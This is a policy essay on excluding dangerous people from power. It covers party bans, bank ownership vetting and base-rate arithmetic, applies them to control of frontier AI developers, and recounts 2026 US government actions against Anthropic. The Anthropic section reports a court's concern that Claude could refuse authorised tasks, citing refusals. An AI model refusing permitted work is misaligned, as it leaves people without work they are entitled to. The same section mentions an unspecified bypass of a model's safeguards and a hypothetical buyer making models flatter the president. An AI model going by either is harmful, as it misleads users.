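*Defending democracy* (Capoccia, 2001) compares five interwar European countries where extremist parties won many seats. Democracy collapsed in Italy and Germany. It survived in Finland and Czechoslovakia, where extremists held at most about a third of the seats in the lower house, and in Belgium, where they reached just under a quarter. Czechoslovak democracy ended only when Germany dismembered the country in 1938 and 1939.

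Germany also had special laws against extremists, so such laws do not explain the difference. Capoccia gives more weight to the moderate parties closest to the extremists. These parties were losing voters to the extremists and could hope to gain power by joining them. In Italy and Germany, large parts of these parties did so. In the other three countries, leaders who refused eventually prevailed, which left a majority willing to enforce the laws.

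Bans alone achieved little in Czechoslovakia. The government banned two German nationalist parties in October 1933, but most of their members moved to a new one, which won about two-thirds of the Sudeten German vote in 1935. The government could have banned that party too, but its Agrarian ministers opposed a ban. Belgium relied mainly on alliances between parties. When the far-right leader Léon Degrelle forced a by-election in April 1937, the prime minister stood against him with the support of all the traditional parties. Even the Communists stayed out of the race, and Degrelle lost easily.

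A government can use a law written against one group against others too. In Finland, a violent far-right movement called Lapua pushed parliament into passing harsh laws against the Communists. In 1932, after Lapua attempted an armed uprising, the president used the same laws against it. That helped to save Finnish democracy. In Austria, however, the government began by restricting Nazis and Communists and then eliminated all legal opposition.

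Five countries are too few to isolate the effect of any one law. But Capoccia's main finding probably applies to AI too, because a dangerous buyer or president also needs help from people who could refuse it, such as lenders, directors and senators. If those people would rather make a deal, an exclusion rule is unlikely to work.

### Where the votes go

*The After Party*, by the Harvard researchers Kao and Weigand, is the largest study of party bans so far. It covers 1,357 bans in 120 countries since 1900 and compares the vote for the banned party's political faction before and after the ban with trends elsewhere. Bans made no difference to the faction's vote in mature democracies but diverted about half of it in autocracies.

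Kao and Weigand explain that many banned parties come back, that voters otherwise choose a similar party, and that other parties change their programmes to attract these voters. They conclude that a ban can make the banned faction more likely to enter government. In 1951 the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party won 11% of the vote in the German state of Lower Saxony. The Federal Constitutional Court banned it the next year, and after the 1955 election another right-wing party, the German Party, held the state's premiership for the only time in its history.

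The averages warrant some caution. Governments are more likely to ban a growing movement, so a faction whose vote held steady after a ban might have gained votes without it. Bans also differ in purpose. Kouba's *The Consequences of Proscribing Political Parties in Latin America since 1990* counts hundreds of bans in the region, where the practice is very unlike Europe's.

The Spanish ban on Batasuna, the political wing of the Basque armed group ETA, allows a closer comparison because it lasted longer in some municipalities than in others. Courts kept the party out of local elections in every Basque municipality in 2003 but only in some of them in 2007, and it was legal again by 2011. Arenas Jal (2021), in *Party bans, deterrence or backlash?*, found that the party's later support was lower where the ban had lasted longer. This suggests that some voters got to know other parties while their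 own was banned, and stayed with them. But the courts did not choose the municipalities at random, so those with the longer ban may have differed in other ways.

In regional elections the effect was larger but did not last. In 2009 the courts kept the Basque radical left off the ballot, and its leaders asked supporters to cast an unofficial ballot paper. Casal Bértoa and Bourne (2015), in *Prescribing Democracy?*, report that spoiled ballots rose from 0.3% to 8.8%. The radical left's absence from parliament allowed parties opposed to Basque nationalism to form a government. In 2012 a coalition that included the radical left won 25% of the vote. ETA had announced the end of its armed campaign a year earlier, so this result does not prove that the ban backfired.

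Other parties returned much faster. In 2004 a Belgian court ruled that the far-right Vlaams Blok had broken the law against racism, and the ruling threatened the party's state funding. The party dissolved itself and re-formed as Vlaams Belang the same day. The political scientist Tim Bale called this an "effective" but not "technical" ban. The new party still won about 23% of the vote in Flanders in 2024. In Turkey, Refah's successor took 15.4% of the vote in 1999, down from Refah's 21.4% in 1995. After the Constitutional Court banned the successor too, most of its leaders founded the Justice and Development Party, which won the 2002 election and has governed ever since.

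Barring one candidate may have similar results. After Romania excluded Georgescu, another far-right politician, George Simion, led the first round of the new election with 40%, according to the Centre for European Reform's *Political bans may be legal, but they are unlikely to save democracy*. Simion's share was well above Georgescu's 23%, but he lost the second round, so the exclusion and the voters together kept the far right out of the presidency.

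Bans on organisations that do not contest elections may work better. The Loop's *Why democracies ban extremist organisations* describes German cases in which banning one group plausibly discouraged others or made it harder for them to operate. The effect depended on how well officials understood the wider network.

Most of these studies measure votes, but advocates of militant democracy care whether democracy lasts. In *Is Militant Democracy Effective?*, Schmotz and Gerschewski set out to test whether militant democracy helps democracy last, using data on democracies from 1945 to 2024. They look at public confidence in institutions, gradual democratic decline and outright breakdown.

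The evidence on votes also applies only indirectly to AI. Voters whose party is banned still hold the same views and can support its successor at every later election, whereas Larkfield's investor has no voters to pass on. And if the most dangerous period in AI development is short, an exclusion that works for only three years, as the Basque one did, might be enough. However, a country that bans the wrong party can correct the mistake before the next election, while a country with only one frontier developer might get only one decision about who buys it.

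### What bank screening achieves

Few studies measure whether vetting buyers and managers makes banks behave better. Regulators rarely refuse anyone formally, and people who expect a refusal often withdraw or never apply, so nobody can see how the people kept out would have run a bank. Researchers have mostly studied whether the things regulators look for predict good conduct.

Among financial advisers, past misconduct predicts further misconduct. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, covers every financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. This supports checking the past conduct of anyone buying an AI developer, although selling someone an unsuitable pension is very different from concealing safety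 test results.

Competence is a less reliable guide. Harald Hau and Marcel Thum found that, among the 29 largest German banks, those whose supervisory boards had less financial experience tended to lose more in the crisis that began in 2007. But Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found that American banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. Experts may be better at spotting risks but also more willing to take them. A test of technical skill for those who control an AI developer could therefore admit the people most confident that they don't need a safety committee.

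In the best-known failure of American bank screening, regulators asked the right question but the buyer lied. In 1981 the Federal Reserve let a group of Middle Eastern investors buy a bank holding company in Washington after receiving assurances that they were not acting for BCCI, a bank based in Luxembourg. BCCI secretly controlled the company for years, until regulators uncovered the arrangement and, in 1991, closed BCCI for fraud. An AI regulator would face the same problem if a buyer were secretly acting for a president or a foreign state, and might have less than ten years to discover it.

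### An invented example

The harm from mistakes depends on how rare dangerous people are. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people want to control a frontier developer over time, and 20 of them would dismantle the constraints on it. A regulator's test catches 80% of the 20 but wrongly flags 10% of the other 980.

The test excludes 16 dangerous people, misses 4, and wrongly excludes 98 others. Only about 14% of the people it excludes are dangerous, even though the test sounds fairly accurate. It wrongly excludes about six people for each dangerous person it keeps out, so it is worth using only if one dangerous controller would do more harm than about six wrongful exclusions.

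In general, that break-even point is *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ *sp*, where *p* is the share of candidates who are dangerous, *s* is the share of dangerous candidates the test catches, and *f* is the share of harmless candidates it flags.

| Invented case | Rightly excluded | Wrongly excluded | Dangerous people who pass | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 16 | 98 | 4 | 6.1 |
| Only 2 in 1,000 are dangerous | 1.6 | 99.8 | 0.4 | 62.4 |
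| Stricter proof: catches 50%, flags 1% | 10 | 9.8 | 10 | 0.98 |

A bad controller does more harm if its decisions are irreversible, which strengthens the case for an exclusion test. Suppose a successor could undo the decisions, and the harm equaled that of three wrongful exclusions, so the original test would not be worth using. If the damage were instead permanent and a hundred times worse, the same test would easily be worth using.

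A lower base rate makes the test harder to justify. If only 2 people in 1,000 are dangerous, the test is justified only if a bad controller would do more harm than about 62 wrongful exclusions. At 1 in 10,000, the figure is about 1,250. Any argument about exclusion therefore has to consider both the size of the catastrophe and how rare dangerous buyers are, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

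Irreversibility also affects how much proof to require. Compared with the stricter test in the last row, the looser test in the first row stops six additional dangerous people but wrongly excludes about 88 additional people. The looser test is better if one bad controller does more harm than about 15 wrongful exclusions. The case for a loose test grows with the size of the feared catastrophe, but loose tests are also the easiest for officials to abuse.

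Suppose there is only one developer and one buyer, and the buyer has a 2% chance of being dangerous before the test. That chance falls to about 0.5% if the buyer passes and rises to about 14% if the buyer fails. Refusing a sale because of a 14% chance of permanent catastrophe may be reasonable. It would be much harder to justify barring voters from choosing a candidate who has an 86% chance of being harmless.

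The example assumes the regulator makes only honest mistakes. An official who wants to help an ally can approve the one person the rule was meant to stop, and one who wants to harm a rival can flag someone harmless.

### Exclusion as a weapon of incumbents

Thailand's Constitutional Court has repeatedly dissolved parties that did well against the country's military and royalist establishment. A tribunal dissolved Thai Rak Thai, the party of the deposed prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra, in 2007. The court dissolved its successor in December 2008, while that party was leading the government, and the opposition then took power. In 2020 it dissolved Future Forward because of a loan from the party's leader. Future Forward's successor, Move Forward, won 151 of 500 seats in the 2023 election, more than any other party.

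Move Forward had campaigned to soften the law against insulting the monarchy, which carries up to 15 years in prison. In August 2024 Thailand's Constitutional Court ruled unanimously that this campaign was an attempt to overthrow the constitutional order, dissolved the party, and barred its executives from politics for ten years. The procedure formally resembles Germany's, since a constitutional court applied a written standard protecting the constitutional order. But a military government had shaped the 2017 constitution and chosen the senators who sat until 2024, and under that constitution the Senate approves the court's judges.

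Officials can also abuse approval power without refusing anyone. In July 2025, the FCC voted two to one to let the film company Skydance take over CBS's television stations in its $8 billion merger with Paramount. The review had run past the commission's informal 180-day target. Three weeks before the vote, Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle President Trump's lawsuit over how CBS had edited an interview with Kamala Harris, his election opponent. Paramount said the settlement was unrelated to the merger.

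Skydance also promised the FCC that the merged company would have no diversity programmes and that, for at least two years, an ombudsman would review complaints of bias at CBS News. The chairman, Brendan Carr, welcomed these promises as a way to restore trust in the news. The dissenting commissioner, Anna Gomez, objected that the commission was interfering with editorial decisions that the First Amendment protects. Whoever is right, a company that needs approval has a strong reason to offer officials things the law doesn't let them demand. The buyer of an AI developer might offer to make the developer's models more flattering about the president.

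Wider evidence from banking also suggests that discretion works badly where the institutions around the supervisor are weak. Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine used a survey of more than 2,500 companies in 37 countries to study corruption in bank lending. They found that giving supervisors more power over banks did not make lending more honest, but forcing banks to publish accurate information did. The study did not examine powers over bank ownership separately.

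### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government's two main actions against Anthropic in 2026 are the best recent evidence of how officials may use discretionary powers over a developer, although neither was about who owned or ran the company.

The first action resulted from a failed negotiation. Anthropic was willing to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for anything except mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for every lawful purpose and did not think a private supplier should tell the military how to operate. According to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned the company in late February that if it held out, the Pentagon might designate it either as essential to national security under the Defense Production Act or as a supply chain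 risk.

On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk, a label the government had usually reserved for foreign adversaries. Letters to Anthropic in early March relied on two different statutes, so the company sued in two courts.

Anthropic won in California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under one statute was "illegal and baseless". Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that the Pentagon had raised the company's risk level in an internal memorandum because of its contact with the press. Judge Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for public criticism and had given it no notice or chance to reply, although the company could have "readily dispelled" a basic misunderstanding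 about its technology.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but not out of the rest of the government. Anthropic was challenging the ruling in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

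The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in knowing that a supplier's product will work in a crisis, and it can choose another supplier if it isn't sure. But the reasoning that won in court in Washington could apply to many other developers, since they all train their own models and can usually update them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. The court found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, though it also cited tasks that the model had refused.

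### Eighteen days without two models

On Friday 12 June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, the government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost every new model.

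AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Trump had signed an order ten days earlier making government vetting of new models voluntary. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a model, but it wanted that power to come from a statute with a fair, transparent process based on technical facts.

The government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 from 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releasing Fable, Mythos and future models. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* describes officials' broader concern that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might misuse advanced models. OpenAI also delayed the full release of a model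 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he accepted safety testing but did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

Some of the government's concern may have been justified. A weakness in a model's safeguards can be dangerous, and officials may be unable to publish what they know about it. The order also ended quickly, but it ended by agreement before any court had ruled on it, and the agreement covered models that did not yet exist. A company losing customers every day may accept terms it could have defeated in court.

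These events show that officials can seriously harm a developer within hours, and that at least once, according to Judge Lin, they did so to punish criticism. They do not show how the same officials would treat a developer's buyer. No founder lost a vote, and Anthropic listed its shares in November while the dispute with the Pentagon continued. But if the Pentagon had also had the power to decide whether Anthropic's leaders were suitable, it could have cited their refusal to allow autonomous weapons as proof that they were unsuitable, and the developer most willing to resist a president would have been the easiest to exclude.

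### Who could decide

The power to exclude could go to a court, a regulator, a large majority of the legislature or several governments acting together.

| Decider | Safeguards it usually offers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A court | Published law, evidence from both sides, written reasons and an appeal | Judges may defer to the government on security, or owe their seats to one side |
| An independent regulator | Published criteria, specialist staff, a deadline and an appeal to a court | The president can probably dismiss its members |
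| A legislative supermajority | Agreement from more than one party, but often no fixed criteria and no appeal | Allies can protect a dangerous president, or large parties can combine against a small one |
| Several governments | Consent from leaders who answer to different voters | Decisions are slow, and each government may favour its own companies |

Spain's ban on Batasuna combined several of these. In August 2002, 88% of Spain's members of parliament voted to request the ban (Powell 2002, *Spain and the Basques*). The Supreme Court decided the case in 2003, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2009. Such a large majority made it hard to dismiss the request as one party's attack on a rival. But that majority would have given less protection to a small party that all the others disliked, so the courts' role mattered.

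Similarly, a regulator could investigate the owners of an AI developer, and a court could decide whether to exclude them. The regulator would have the technical staff, and the court would be harder for a president to control, at least in a country where presidents cannot easily replace judges. Barring a candidate from office should be harder than excluding an owner, and could require a supermajority to bring the case as well as a court to decide it.

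Published criteria help only if they are narrow. "Supply chain risk" was a published criterion, but it applies to anyone who trains and updates a model, which is the whole industry. The law should also limit what a regulator may accept in return for approval. A promise to keep Larkfield's safety committee is obviously connected with safety, but a promise about its models' output on politicians is not.

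The burden of proof can differ by issue. A buyer knows where the money came from, so it is fair to make the buyer prove it. The government should have to prove that the buyer is dangerous, because an honest buyer cannot prove there is no secret plan. For candidates, the government should bear the burden of proof on every issue.

Deadlines are hard to design. If silence counted as approval, as it does for banks, a president who wanted an ally to buy Larkfield could tell the regulator to do nothing. A hostile regulator could block any buyer by doing nothing if silence counted as refusal. A missed deadline could instead send the case to a court automatically, with the sale on hold for a few weeks while the court considered it. Exclusions should also expire, perhaps after five years, unless the government proves its case again.

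Appeals usually protect only rejected buyers. When a regulator approves the president's business partner, nobody appeals, because the buyer and the seller are both satisfied. The law could let state attorneys general or a minority of the legislature challenge an approval. Foreign governments can already block an approved buyer in some cases. British ministers, for example, might be able to block a sale of Larkfield because it has a laboratory in London.

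With two decision-makers, the law must also specify whether either can exclude a buyer alone or both must agree. Suppose each applies the hypothetical test above and their mistakes are unrelated. If either can exclude, they stop 19 of the 20 dangerous people but wrongly exclude 186 others. If both must agree, they stop 13 and wrongly exclude only 10. Letting either exclude alone makes sense for buying a developer, if the feared harm is permanent. Requiring both to agree makes more sense for public office, where a wrongful exclusion does more harm.
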